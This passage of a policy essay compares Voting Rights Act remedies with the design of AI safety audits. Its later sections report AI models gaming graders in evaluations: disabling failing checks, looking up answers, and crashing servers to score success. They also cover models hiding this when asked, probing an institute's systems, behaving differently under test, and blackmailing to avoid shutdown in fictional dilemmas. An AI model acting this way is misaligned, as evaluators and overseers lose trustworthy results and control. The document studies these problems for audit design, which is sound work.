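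The federal government has also moved away from effects tests outside voting. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles federal complaints about hiring, set out to close its remaining cases based only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive federal money. A rejected applicant can still sue over disparate impact under the employment statute, but usually has to find the evidence and pay for the case without the commission's help.

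### Three verdicts on one AI criterion

The same three approaches can apply to the 99 percent refusal test from the poison example. Suppose three developers each adopt the test, and all three models pass. Independent testers then try to get the same help by splitting each request into smaller questions.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why it chose this test | Its model had failed a harder one | It did not think of split-up questions | It wanted a test it was sure to pass |
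| Testers who got complete help | 92% | 92% | 1% |
| Verdict on wording | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Verdict on intent | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Verdict on effect | Fail | Fail | Pass |

An auditor who only reads the policies cannot tell these developers apart. Reading them is still worthwhile because it takes little time and can reveal an exemption for internal use or a threshold that no model will ever reach. But it favors companies with good lawyers and could penalize a small developer with a vague policy but excellent testing.

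To judge intent, the auditor needs the developer's drafts, dates, messages and abandoned tests. Only the developer has these, and it can stop writing down its motives if it expects an inquiry into them. An intent test also clears Developer B, whose model is as dangerous as Developer A's. Honest mistakes like B's may well be the more common problem, because nobody yet knows how to test for many of these dangers. Motive still matters for what a regulator does next. Developer A has already seen the harder test and dropped it, but Developer B will probably adopt it once someone explains it.

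An auditor without access to the messages could try to infer intent from effect, as in *Gomillion*. Suppose outside experts write 40 reasonable versions of the refusal test, and the model fails 38 of them. A developer that chose a version at random would have a 5 percent chance of picking one that its model passes. If the developer's version is one of those two, the auditor has a reason to ask for an explanation but doesn't have proof, because about five of every 100 honest developers in the same position would pick a passing version by chance.

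The developer's explanation should not get the protection that *Callais* gives a state's partisan goals. A company could say one of its goals was to release the model this year. If critics could propose only tests that served that goal equally well, they could never propose one the model would fail.

Judging by effect means finding out what happens after approval. An auditor could study records of how people used the model, reports of incidents, and trials in which testers attempt the whole task. The auditor would have to account for the number of users when comparing models. If a model with 100 million users contributes to ten poisonings and a model with 100,000 users contributes to one, the popular model's rate per user is 100 times lower. The auditor would also have to estimate how many of the poisoners would have managed without any model, or might blame the developer for crimes it did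 not make easier.

### Why a clean record proves little about catastrophes

Registration rolls provide plenty of evidence of the effects of disfranchisement. A large employer can likewise count thousands of applicants in a year, so an effects test for hiring discrimination is practical whenever someone collects the data.

The worst risks from AI are different because they may be both rare and enormous. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, which most people would consider far too high. It would still have about a 95 percent chance (0.99^5) of causing none in five years. A model with a tenth of that yearly risk would have about a 99.5 percent chance, so five years without a catastrophe would hardly help an auditor tell the two apart.

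To show with 95 percent confidence that the yearly risk of catastrophe is below 1 percent, an auditor would need about 300 years of use without one, since 0.99^299 is roughly 0.05. Showing that the risk is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 years. Running 300 copies for one year would not provide the same evidence, because the copies share the same faults and face the same conditions. Developers also replace each model long before it has a useful record, and the next model may be able to do much more damage.

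If a catastrophe occurred, the evidence would come too late for the people harmed. An effects test in voting has a similar delay, but a court can restore a citizen's vote for the next election.

A regulator can instead count smaller events, such as a model helping with part of a dangerous task or ignoring an instruction to stop. These happen often enough to allow comparisons between models. But they are also proxies, and someone has to show that models with fewer small failures are less likely to cause a large one. A careful developer may report more of these events than a careless one because it searches for them more thoroughly.

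## The Voting Rights Act's remedies and the design of audits

Judging a rule by its effects usually means waiting until it has done harm. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 let federal officials act earlier in the places with the worst records. They could suspend a voting test without first proving a case against each registrar, and block a new rule before it took effect. An AI regulator could copy much of this design.

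### Why Congress stopped relying on lawsuits

Congress had already tried to make lawsuits effective against voting discrimination. The Civil Rights Act of 1957 let the Attorney General sue, the 1960 act gave him access to local records and let courts register voters, and the 1964 act sped up hearings. Suits were still slow. After four years of litigation, Dallas County, Alabama, had only 383 registered Black voters.

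Black registration also rose slowly statewide. In *Katzenbach*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted the Attorney General's estimate that Black registration in Mississippi rose from 4.4 percent in 1954 to 6.4 percent in 1964. At that pace, Black registration would have taken more than 300 years to reach the white rate of about 70 percent. In Louisiana, the Black registration rate rose by a tenth of a percentage point in nine years.

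Congress concluded that suing one county at a time would not work. The House passed the Voting Rights Act 328 to 74 and the Senate 79 to 18, and it became law on August 6, 1965.

### How the remedies worked

A coverage formula determined where the strongest remedies applied. It covered any state or county that met two conditions:

- on November 1, 1964, it had a "test or device", meaning a test of reading, understanding, education or character, or a rule that existing voters vouch for new ones
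- fewer than half of its voting-age residents were registered on that date, or fewer than half voted in the 1964 presidential election

The Attorney General determined the first and the Director of the Census the second, and no court could review their findings. Nobody had to prove that an official had discriminated. Both dates had passed before Congress wrote the formula, so a state could not avoid coverage by rewriting its laws.

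On August 7, the day after the Act became law, the formula covered Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina, Virginia and 26 counties in North Carolina. It also covered Alaska and a county in Arizona, which Congress had not been worried about. It did not cover Texas, because a poll tax did not count as a test or device. Congress extended coverage to Texas ten years later by adding English-only voting materials to the definition.

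The Act suspended the tests in covered places, so nobody there could lose the vote for failing one. Congress chose to apply to everyone the lenient standard that white applicants had received. It could have ordered registrars to mark the tests fairly, but that would have kept unqualified white voters on the rolls while excluding Black applicants who were no less qualified. It could also have made everyone register again, but it considered this too harsh on white people who had voted all their adult lives.

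Preclearance dealt with replacement rules by requiring an outside authority to approve a change before it took effect. A covered state had to either submit every new voting rule to the Attorney General, who had 60 days to object, or ask a three-judge court in Washington to approve it. In court, the state had to prove that the rule had neither the purpose nor the effect of denying the vote on account of race. Delay had helped Oklahoma and Texas keep their rules in use, but under preclearance a state could not use a new rule while it waited for a decision.

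The requirement also covered harmless changes. When South Carolina moved the closing time of its polls from 6 p.m. to 7 p.m., it technically needed permission. The Attorney General announced in court that he had no objection.

Federal examiners could take over the registrar's decision about who qualified to vote. The Attorney General could have them sent to a covered county if 20 residents filed credible complaints, or if he judged that the county needed them. The examiners applied the state requirements that were still in force, such as age and residence. Local officials had to add everyone the examiners approved to the rolls. Anyone who challenged a name needed sworn statements from two people with personal knowledge. A hearing officer then had 15 days to decide, and the voter could vote in the meantime.

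A covered place could win release by showing the Washington court that it had not used a test to discriminate in the past five years. A few incidents that officials had promptly corrected did not count against it. The court then kept the case open for five more years to guard against renewed discrimination. By January 1968, Alaska and several counties in western states had won release with the Attorney General's consent. Gaston County also sought release when it sued to get its literacy test back.

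### Registration after 1965

The figures below are percentages of voting-age residents registered to vote. The first two rows come from the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Political Participation* (1968), the third from the Department of Justice's *Introduction To Federal Voting Rights Laws*, and the last from the Supreme Court's *Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder* (2013).

| | Alabama, Black | Alabama, white | Mississippi, Black | Mississippi, white |
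|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the Act | 19.3 | 69.2 | 6.7 | 69.9 |
| 1967 | 51.6 | 89.6 | 59.8 | 91.5 |
| 1988 | 68.4 | 75.0 | 74.2 | 80.5 |
| 2004 | 72.9 | 73.8 | 76.1 | 72.3 |

Mississippi's 1967 figures are partly estimates. The state did not know the race of about 176,000 registered voters, and the Commission assumed that three quarters of those who had registered since the Act were Black. If it had left out everyone of unknown race, the Black registration rate would have been 41.1 percent, still six times the earlier rate. White registration also rose, so the gap between white and Black registration rates in Alabama narrowed only from 50 points to 38 in the first two years.

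Local registrars registered most of the new Black voters. They had added about 416,000 by May 1967, while federal examiners in 58 counties had approved 150,767 nonwhite applicants by the end of that year. In the Act's first ten weeks, registrars in counties without examiners registered more than 110,000 Black voters, although the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights found that some registrars in Mississippi and Alabama still refused people who could not read. Suspending the tests had removed the registrars' main excuse for refusing Black applicants, and they knew that examiners might replace them.

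Examiners seemed to help where they went. A private group, the Voter Education Project, compared Black registration rates across counties a year after the Act.

| | Alabama | Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners and a registration drive | 69.5% | 51.7% |
| Examiners only | 63.7% | 41.2% |
| Registration drive only | 57.6% | 34.9% |
| Neither | 45.4% | 24.2% |

The comparison did not account for other differences between the counties, such as how many people worked on farms, and some of the groups were small. But its results match what organizers reported at the time.

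The Attorney General sent examiners sparingly. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights counted 185 counties without examiners where fewer than half of Black adults were registered. John Doar, who ran the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, wanted to send an examiner only where at least a thousand new voters were likely. He worried that people would treat examiners as a substitute for local organizing. The Commission considered the policy too restrictive.

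### The objections, and *Shelby County*

South Carolina argued in *Katzenbach* that Congress could forbid discrimination only in general terms and had to leave specific remedies to the courts. It also objected that the Act treated states unequally and made them prove their innocence. The Supreme Court upheld the challenged provisions. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that Congress could use "any rational means" to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, and that after almost a century of resistance it could shift "the advantage of time and inertia" to the victims. He thought the burden of proof was bearable because the state's officials knew best how they had run their tests.

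Justice Hugo Black accepted the suspension of tests and the examiners but not preclearance. He objected that it made states "beg federal authorities to approve" their laws, as if they were "conquered provinces", and noted that the Constitution's framers had rejected a federal veto over state laws. He said the government could still sue once a law was in force. But lawsuits had taken 26 years to end the white primary in Texas.

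Congress had meant preclearance to last five years but renewed it four times. The last renewal, in 2006, was for 25 years and passed the House 390 to 33 and the Senate 98 to 0. Congress did not update the formula, which still relied on tests and turnout from 1964, 1968 and 1972. Shelby County, Alabama, sued, and in 2013 the Court struck down the formula, five to four. Preclearance remained law but no longer applied anywhere automatically, though a court could still impose it on a government that had violated the Constitution.

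Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "current burdens" must be justified by "current needs". Congress had banned the old tests nationwide, and Black and white citizens now registered at about the same rate. The Attorney General had objected to 14.2 percent of proposed changes in the first decade of preclearance but 0.16 percent in the last decade before the 2006 renewal.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in dissent that the Justice Department had blocked more than 700 changes between 1982 and 2006, and that governments had altered or withdrawn more than 800 others. A city in Shelby County itself tried in 2008 to eliminate its only majority-Black district, and held elections under the new map even after the Department objected. Ending preclearance because it was working, she wrote, was like "throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet". Roberts answered that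 by this reasoning oversight could never end, however good the record became.

A falling objection rate could not show whether officials had stopped wanting discriminatory rules, because it would also fall if they still wanted them but expected a refusal. Releasing a few places from federal review and watching what they did would provide better evidence, and the Act's release procedure allowed for this.

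Roberts had a stronger case against the formula. A dissenting judge in the lower court had compared successful voting-rights suits and found that the five worst uncovered states had worse records than eight of the covered ones. Ginsburg thought Congress could keep an old formula if it still picked out places that needed oversight, and she had strong evidence about Alabama. But a formula based on 1972 data could not add a state whose record had worsened since then.

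### What followed the end of preclearance

Within 24 hours of the ruling, Texas announced that it would enforce its photo ID law, according to the National Constitution Center's *Shelby County v. Holder*. Researchers disagree about how much such changes affected voting.

*Throwing Away the Umbrella* (Komisarchik and White, 2021) compared places that had been under preclearance with places that had not, and found no immediate drop in overall registration or turnout among minority voters. But *Growing Racial Disparities in Voter Turnout, 2008–2022* (Morris and Grange, 2024), written for the Brennan Center, which campaigns for voting rights, found that the gap between white and nonwhite turnout grew almost twice as fast in places formerly under preclearance as in similar places elsewhere.

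The two findings may be compatible, since the second study covers more elections and measures a gap between groups. Turnout is also an imperfect measure of harm. A restrictive law can anger the voters it targets and lead organizers to work harder, so turnout may hold steady even if voting takes more effort. A new district map can weaken a group's votes without preventing anyone from voting.

### A trigger based on results

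Some audit rules take effect when a developer uses a lot of computing power, which is an input rather than a result. The 1965 formula required both a suspect test and a bad result. An AI regulator could similarly investigate whenever a model passes a safety test but does badly in an independent trial of the whole task.

For the refusal test, the trigger might be that more than 5 percent of testers get complete help with the poison. The models from Developers A and B, which each helped 92 percent of testers, would meet that threshold, while Developer C's model, at 1 percent, would not. The regulator would not need to prove why Developer A or B had chosen its test.

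Southern states could not alter the census figures that brought them under the Act, but a developer often controls the usage records and incident reports that show how its model behaves. Someone else would therefore have to run the trial or collect the data.

The EU AI Act has a similar trigger. If a panel of independent scientists suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the European Commission a "qualified alert". The Commission can then do its own evaluation of the model. Because the alert depends on the scientists' judgment rather than a fixed number, it can cover dangers that nobody listed in advance, but the scientists may also hesitate to send it.

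### Suspending a test that no longer works

A regulator should be able to stop accepting a test's results when developers have trained their models on its questions. Developers would still have to show that their models are safe, so they would need another way to do so, such as the trial of the whole task. The Voting Rights Act could suspend literacy tests without replacing them because the aim was to let more people vote, but suspending a safety test without a replacement would let more unsafe models through.

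The regulator would also have to decide what to do about models that had already passed. Congress did not make white voters register again. An AI regulator has less reason to be lenient, because retesting a model doesn't take away anyone's vote, though the regulator could give customers time to switch.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, argue that fixed audit standards can do active harm because they go out of date so fast. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a new model and gained the ability to process and produce images. Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board that would keep revising the standards and the methods for auditing, as similar bodies do for accounting. The board would also examine how a company develops its models, since some faults do not show in the finished product. They warn that regulated companies have captured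 such bodies in other industries.

The EU can already withdraw a standard. A company that follows an officially listed technical standard can presume that it meets the matching requirements of the AI Act. Under a 2012 regulation, a member state or the European Parliament can object that a standard falls short, and the Commission can remove it from the list. The first relevant AI standard is so new that this power has had little chance to matter.

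### Approval before a change

California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice let developers change their safety frameworks first and report the change afterward. Under a preclearance rule, the old limit would stay in force until someone outside the company approved the new one. The developer has the evidence, so by Warren's reasoning it would have to prove that the change did not weaken safety.

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration's process for AI-enabled medical devices is a working model. Under guidance reissued in August 2025, a device maker can submit a plan that describes each future change, how the company will test it, and what could go wrong. If the agency authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without asking again. A significant change outside the plan needs a new review. This process avoids most of the wasted effort in the South Carolina closing-time example.

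A deadline like the Attorney General's 60 days would keep developers from waiting indefinitely, but it could make approval automatic if the regulator is understaffed. If developers submit 40 changes and the staff can examine only 10 in 60 days, the other 30 take effect unexamined. The regulator could let harmless changes through quickly and require explicit approval for any change that raises a risk limit or drops a test.

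### Examiners the developer cannot dismiss

Unlike federal examiners, who did not need the registrar's permission, METR depends on Anthropic's permission for access. The EU AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access to it, including its source code. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026.

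U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems, and developers that refused to take part would not be allowed to release theirs.

The voting examiners could add names to the rolls. The Act also provided for federal observers, who could watch an election but not correct problems themselves. They reported problems to Justice Department lawyers, who could try to persuade local officials or sue. An AI evaluator who can only publish a report is more like an observer. Such an evaluator can still be useful, since the presence of observers often deterred local officials from discriminating. But if an evaluator finds a dangerous fault the day before a release, someone needs the power to delay the release.

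The 185 counties without examiners show the weakness of a power that officials can choose not to use. A law could instead require an outside evaluation whenever a trigger is met, and let the regulator decide only how thorough the evaluation should be.

### A way out

Permanent oversight does not reward careful developers, and it occupies staff who could be examining others. Under the EU AI Act, a developer can ask the Commission to reconsider its designation of a model as posing systemic risk after six months, if new facts have arisen. The Voting Rights Act's 1965 release procedure was similar but required a five-year record.

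For AI, years without a catastrophe would prove little on their own, because a dangerous model can easily go that long without causing one. A better condition for release would be a record of independent tests in which examiners found few serious faults and the developer fixed them promptly. Release could mean fewer evaluations instead of none. The regulator could also keep the case open, as the Washington court did, and restore full oversight if a later model failed.

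*Shelby County* also suggests giving the trigger itself an expiry date. If the regulator had to recalculate it every two years from recent data, it would stop covering developers that had improved and start covering newly risky ones.

### Precise rules and broad standards

All of these remedies depend on how precisely the law describes what it requires. Legal scholars distinguish a rule, such as a speed limit of 60, from a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. Among audit criteria, "Refuse 99 percent of the requests in this test set" is a rule, while "Do not give people substantial help in poisoning others" is a standard.

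Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats the choice between rules and standards largely as a matter of cost. Someone has to work out what the law requires, either before people act, by writing a rule, or afterward, by applying a standard. A rule costs more to write but less to follow and enforce, so it is usually the better choice for common conduct that varies little.

Suppose a rule with a detailed test costs $10 million to design and $10,000 to apply to each system, while a broad standard costs $1 million to write and $100,000 to apply. The rule is cheaper once there are more than 100 audits. On cost alone, this favors rules for hiring software, which thousands of employers may use, and standards for the most advanced models, which only a few companies make. If developers learn to beat the test and the regulator has to redesign it every year, the rule is cheaper only if there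 are more than 100 audits a year.

Kaplow's main comparison assumes that a rule will keep measuring what its makers cared about. In *The Elusive Spirit of the Law*, McBarnet and Whelan (1991) studied "creative compliance", which means obeying a rule while deliberately defeating its purpose. British companies had been hiding debts in businesses they controlled but which fell just outside the legal definition of a subsidiary. Each more exact definition gave their advisers a new boundary to work around. A broad duty to give an honest picture of the company's finances was harder to avoid.

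McBarnet and Whelan doubted that broad duties would stay broad. Companies want to know in advance what is allowed, so they press for guidance, which then works like a set of rules. The same thing happened to New York City's audit law when the city defined "substantially assist or replace" so precisely that employers could arrange to fall outside it.

In *Rules and Principles*, John Braithwaite (2002) accepts that precise rules work well for simple, stable activities. He argues that broad principles can be more predictable when the activity is complex and changing and a lot of money is at stake, because powerful companies can exploit a mass of detailed rules. He proposes combining the two by making the principle binding and treating the detailed rules as guidance, so that following them is good evidence of compliance but not a complete defense. In his research on nursing homes, Australian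 inspectors applying 31 broad standards agreed with one another more often than American inspectors checking hundreds of specific rules.

The EU takes a similar approach to advanced models. The AI Act imposes a binding duty, and a voluntary code gives the details. California's law gives details but doesn't state the principle behind them.

Under a binding principle, a developer could not rely on a high refusal score if a poisoner could still get help by splitting up the request. But someone would have to decide what counts as "substantial help". If a model supplies three of the eight steps and a library book supplies the rest, one examiner might pass the model and another might fail it, both with good reasons.

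The understanding clause was also a broad standard, and registrars used it to reject anyone they chose. The preclearance test of "purpose" and "effect" left room for judgment too, but the officials who applied it did not work for the state they were judging. The state could also take its case to a court, and any appeal from there went directly to the Supreme Court. An AI law could add similar checks by requiring examiners to publish their reasons and letting developers appeal to a body that can review the same evidence.

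Examiners could also publish sample cases to make their decisions more consistent. Developers would then train their models on those cases, so examiners would still have to test a model on new ones even if it handled every published case well.

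## Where the comparison fails

Congress wrote the Voting Rights Act for states that had spent 75 years deliberately keeping Black citizens from voting. Most people who write AI tests are trying to measure something difficult, and they often measure it badly. An auditor who treats every weak test like a literacy test will accuse honest people and be unprepared for problems that never arose under the voting laws, such as a model that tampers with its own test.

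### Bad faith or bad measurement

The literacy tests did what the convention leaders openly wanted, but a poor AI safety test usually doesn't do what its designers wanted, which was to find out whether a model is safe.

Many AI tests are weak because nobody has settled what they should measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that more than half of the 445 benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed used a contested definition of what they were measuring or gave no definition. Slightly under half gave no argument or evidence that they measured the intended property.

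For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One, who worked on mental health, said even psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. He had organized training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labeling to bring his experts closer to agreement. Someone who wanted an easy test would probably not go to that trouble. But another interviewee thought companies often publicized safety benchmarks as public relations, so they could say their product was fine. Five interviews are too few to establish which motive is more common.

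American courts have a method for inferring bad faith when nobody admits to it. In the Supreme Court case *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Corp* (1977), a Chicago suburb had refused to rezone land where a nonprofit developer wanted to build low-cost housing. The refusal arguably harmed minorities more, since they made up 18 percent of the area's population but 40 percent of the income groups eligible for the housing. The Court said that, besides the usual evidence of intent, judges could consider whether officials had ignored factors they normally considered important.

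The village won. It had reserved the area for single-family homes since 1959, followed its usual procedure and held two extra hearings. The Court said it would have been "a far different case" if the village had suddenly changed the zoning when it learned of the plan.

The evidence against North Carolina's 2013 voting law was stronger. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* describes how legislators expanded a short photo identification bill into a long list of restrictions right after *Shelby County* ended preclearance. They had asked for data on how Black and white residents voted, and the final law restricted the methods that Black residents used more. In 2016 a federal appeals court found that the legislature had targeted Black voters "with almost surgical precision". An AI auditor could look for similar evidence and for innocent explanations of it.

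| North Carolina, 2013 | A developer's equivalent | An innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators got data on voting methods by race, then cut those that Black residents used more | It runs ten tests and keeps only the two its model passes | The other eight had faults that outside experts can confirm |
| The bill expanded right after federal oversight ended | It drops a test right after an outside reviewer loses access | It had scheduled the change months earlier |
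| The state said the ID rule would prevent fraud, but exempted absentee ballots, where it had evidence of alleged fraud | It says it tests for help with poisons, but leaves out the method its own staff found easiest | Another of its tests covers that method |

One such sign is rarely enough to prove intent, because honest mistakes are common. Suppose 10 of every 100 weak AI criteria are deliberately weak, and developers quietly drop a failed test in 80 percent of the deliberate cases and 10 percent of the honest ones. An auditor who investigates every dropped test would find 8 deliberate cases and 9 honest ones, so an accusation would be wrong more often than right.

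Suppose the auditor finds a second, independent sign that appears in 60 percent of the deliberate cases and 10 percent of the honest ones. About 5 deliberate cases and 1 honest one would show both signs, so bad faith would be much the more likely explanation. Someone studying the Southern conventions can start from a much higher estimate of the chance of bad faith, because the delegates announced their purpose.

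Under *Arlington Heights*, even proof of a bad motive did not automatically settle a case, because the village could still have tried to show that it would have made the same decision anyway. Likewise, a developer with an embarrassing email about choosing an easy test should be able to show that independent experts had already recommended it. A regulator needs to settle these questions before punishing a developer for bad faith, but it can stop relying on a bad test without settling them.

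### Wrongly rejected and wrongly approved

Voting tests and safety audits can each make two kinds of mistake.

| | The test approves | The test rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Should pass: an eligible citizen, or a safe model | Correct | A citizen loses the vote, or the public has to do without a safe model |
| Should fail: someone too young to vote, or a dangerous model | An ineligible person votes, or the public gets a dangerous model | Correct |

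The voting tests did their harm in the top right cell, and a defeated safety audit does its harm in the bottom middle one.

People who lose the vote usually know it, and some of them complain or sue. Investigators can often count them. In the 2014 election, when North Carolina's law was in force, 11,993 people registered during the early-voting period but could not vote because the law had ended same-day registration. Officials also did not count 1,387 ballots because they were cast in the wrong precinct. Black voters were overrepresented in both groups.

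Nobody has a similar reason to report a wrongly approved model. The developer is pleased with the result, customers assume the audit worked, and the people the model will harm don't yet know about it. An auditor therefore has to look for mistakes among the models that passed.

The Justice Department could start with the registrars' rejections, but an AI auditor looking for dangerous models that passed a safety test needs to recheck the passing models. Suppose 100 models take the test, 90 pass, and 5 of those 90 are dangerous. Rechecking the 10 that failed would find none of those 5. Rechecking 20 of the passing models, chosen at random, would have about a 72 percent chance of finding at least one.

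The two cases also call for different defaults when there is doubt. The Voting Rights Act let people vote while a challenge to their registration was pending. Letting a model stay on sale while it is under investigation would expose the public to any risk it poses.

The number of mistakes is also a poor guide to the harm they do. Each citizen wrongly turned away loses one vote, but a wrongly approved chatbot might insult its users or help someone make a poison. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguished between levels of harm. Only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Most of the 210 reported only how often a model passed or failed.

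Hiring software is closer to the voting laws because it can wrongly reject people. Auditors who approve a biased hiring tool make one mistake, and the tool then produces others when it screens applicants. An auditor has to check whether the tool deserved its approval, while someone investigating the tool has to look at the applicants it rejected.

### A test-taker that changes its answers

Someone who studied for an honest reading test would learn to read, which is what the test's defenders said they wanted. An AI model can raise its score without acquiring the property the test is supposed to measure. It may do this by finding a shortcut during the test or through training beforehand.

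Hamin and Edelman described such shortcuts in December 2025 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center. CAISI's tests gave models tools, such as a command line, for programming and computer security tasks. CAISI used AI to search its old test records for cheating, and people then confirmed the successful cases. CAISI divides cheating into two categories. In "solution contamination", a model finds information that gives away the answer. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the automatic scoring system without doing the task as intended.

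| Test | Intended task | What some models did | Category | Share of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Break into practice systems to find a secret string | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real fault in a program | Looked up a later version with the fault already fixed | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real fault in a program | Disabled a check or wrote code to suit the scoring tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
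| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version | Attack a server through a specified weakness | Crashed the server in some other way | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

In one CVE-Bench task, OpenAI's GPT-4o was supposed to write a request that would send a server into an endless loop. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring system counted this as a success. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini was supposed to fix the cause of a failing check, but it switched the check off instead.

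The rates are minimums, because the search may have missed some cases. They count only successful cheating, and CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench task, and some did so on most of their attempts, but no guess was right.

A low rate of cheating can still distort a score. If a model properly solves 5 percent of the CVE-Bench tasks and passes another 4.8 percent by cheating, its score nearly doubles.

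"Cheating" may suggest more guilt than the evidence supports. CAISI's *Background* explains that a measurement's validity depends on whether the model defeated the evaluator's intent, not on what the model intended. Some of CAISI's own instructions were also at fault. According to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI had not told models that they couldn't look up Cybench answers online. This was an honest mistake by a public body with no model to sell, and it changed the results. CAISI has since clarified its rules and decided to run its programming tests without internet access.

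The models in CAISI's records are now old, but newer ones still cheat. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that every model it checked tried to cheat on its computer security tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five and GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating as 14.1 percent, which is not comparable with CAISI's rates for successful cheating.

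A setup error made one of the British tests impossible. The model taking it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, and set off a security alert. Asking models afterward whether they had cheated was not a reliable check, because they did not always admit what they had done. They described it as wrong less than half the time.

Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. CAISI cites an experiment in which Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic researchers gave models impossible versions of common tests and found that the more capable ones generally cheated more often. AISI saw no clear trend in its own tests, and thinks a developer's training methods also have a large effect.

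Cheating can make a model look more dangerous than it is, which is the opposite of the usual mistake in a safety audit. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a huge margin of error. METR considered none of these estimates reliable. A regulator that restricted models above 100 hours could have restricted this one or let it through, depending only on how it counted cheating.

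### Training that fixes the score

A developer can also ruin a test while sincerely trying to correct the fault it revealed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used tests that put a model in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of these tests on average.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in similar dilemmas, which lowered the rate of misbehavior only to 15 percent. Examples in which the model also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3 percent, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1 percent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues considered such training risky because it could "reduce our ability to detect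 misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general".

Material that looked much less like the test worked better. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. These conversations lowered the test rate about as much as the largest set of test-like examples did, with roughly 1/28 of the text, and the model trained on them also did better on a separate audit.

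Anthropic had trained one of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the test-like cases. That model almost never used blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The two models also differed in other ways, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than the experiments do. The experiments mostly used small and medium-sized models, and the audits could not cover every situation.

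Training directly on a fault is sometimes sensible. Kutasov and colleagues would do so for a narrow problem, such as one known trick for getting past a model's safeguards. But an auditor who saw only the fall from 22 percent to 1 percent could easily conclude that the developer had solved a much wider problem. The auditor would need to know which tests had influenced the training and to try the model on other tests.

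Some models can also distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen deliberately built cars that could recognize an emissions test. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* says the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that turned the emissions controls fully on only during official tests. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm health.

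Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. These readings closely matched the official test procedure. The EPA had made its test repeatable so that it could compare cars fairly, which also made the test easy to recognize.

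In the Volkswagen case, people planned the evasion, as they did in the Southern conventions, and the product behaved differently under test, as some AI models do. But a car could not have learned to do this by itself, whereas an AI model may pick up such behavior in training without anyone at the company wanting it. A defeat device in a car is therefore strong evidence of bad faith in a way that a model's better behavior in tests is not.

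The Environmental Protection Agency first accused Volkswagen in September 2015 and announced new screening for defeat devices a week later. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. An AI evaluator can screen for similar behavior by varying the test conditions and comparing the results with records of ordinary use.

The agency had two advantages that AI evaluators often lack. It could measure the same gas on the road and in the laboratory, and the law already set a limit for that gas and banned devices that defeated the controls.

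### Criteria with no ban behind them

Many AI benchmarks have no law comparable to the Fifteenth Amendment behind them, and their makers may not agree on their purpose. The people Li and colleagues interviewed thought safety benchmarks could measure progress, compare models or hold developers to account. But they often didn't know whether anyone used their benchmarks in these ways, and one said it was generally unclear what followed from a good or bad score. Those in industry relied on their own tests, usage records and user feedback to judge their companies' systems.

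People can also disagree about what a safe answer is. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he has thought about hurting himself. One hospital may want the chatbot to end the conversation and give him the number of a crisis line. Another may want it to keep talking to him while it encourages him to get help. A model that always ends the conversation would satisfy only the first hospital, but its developer would not be evading anything.

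Li and colleagues found this division among benchmark makers too. Some thought that disagreement among the people labeling answers was a fault to correct, while others thought it reflected real differences in what people consider harmful. If the second group is right, a single pass mark may hide a choice about whose view of safety counts.

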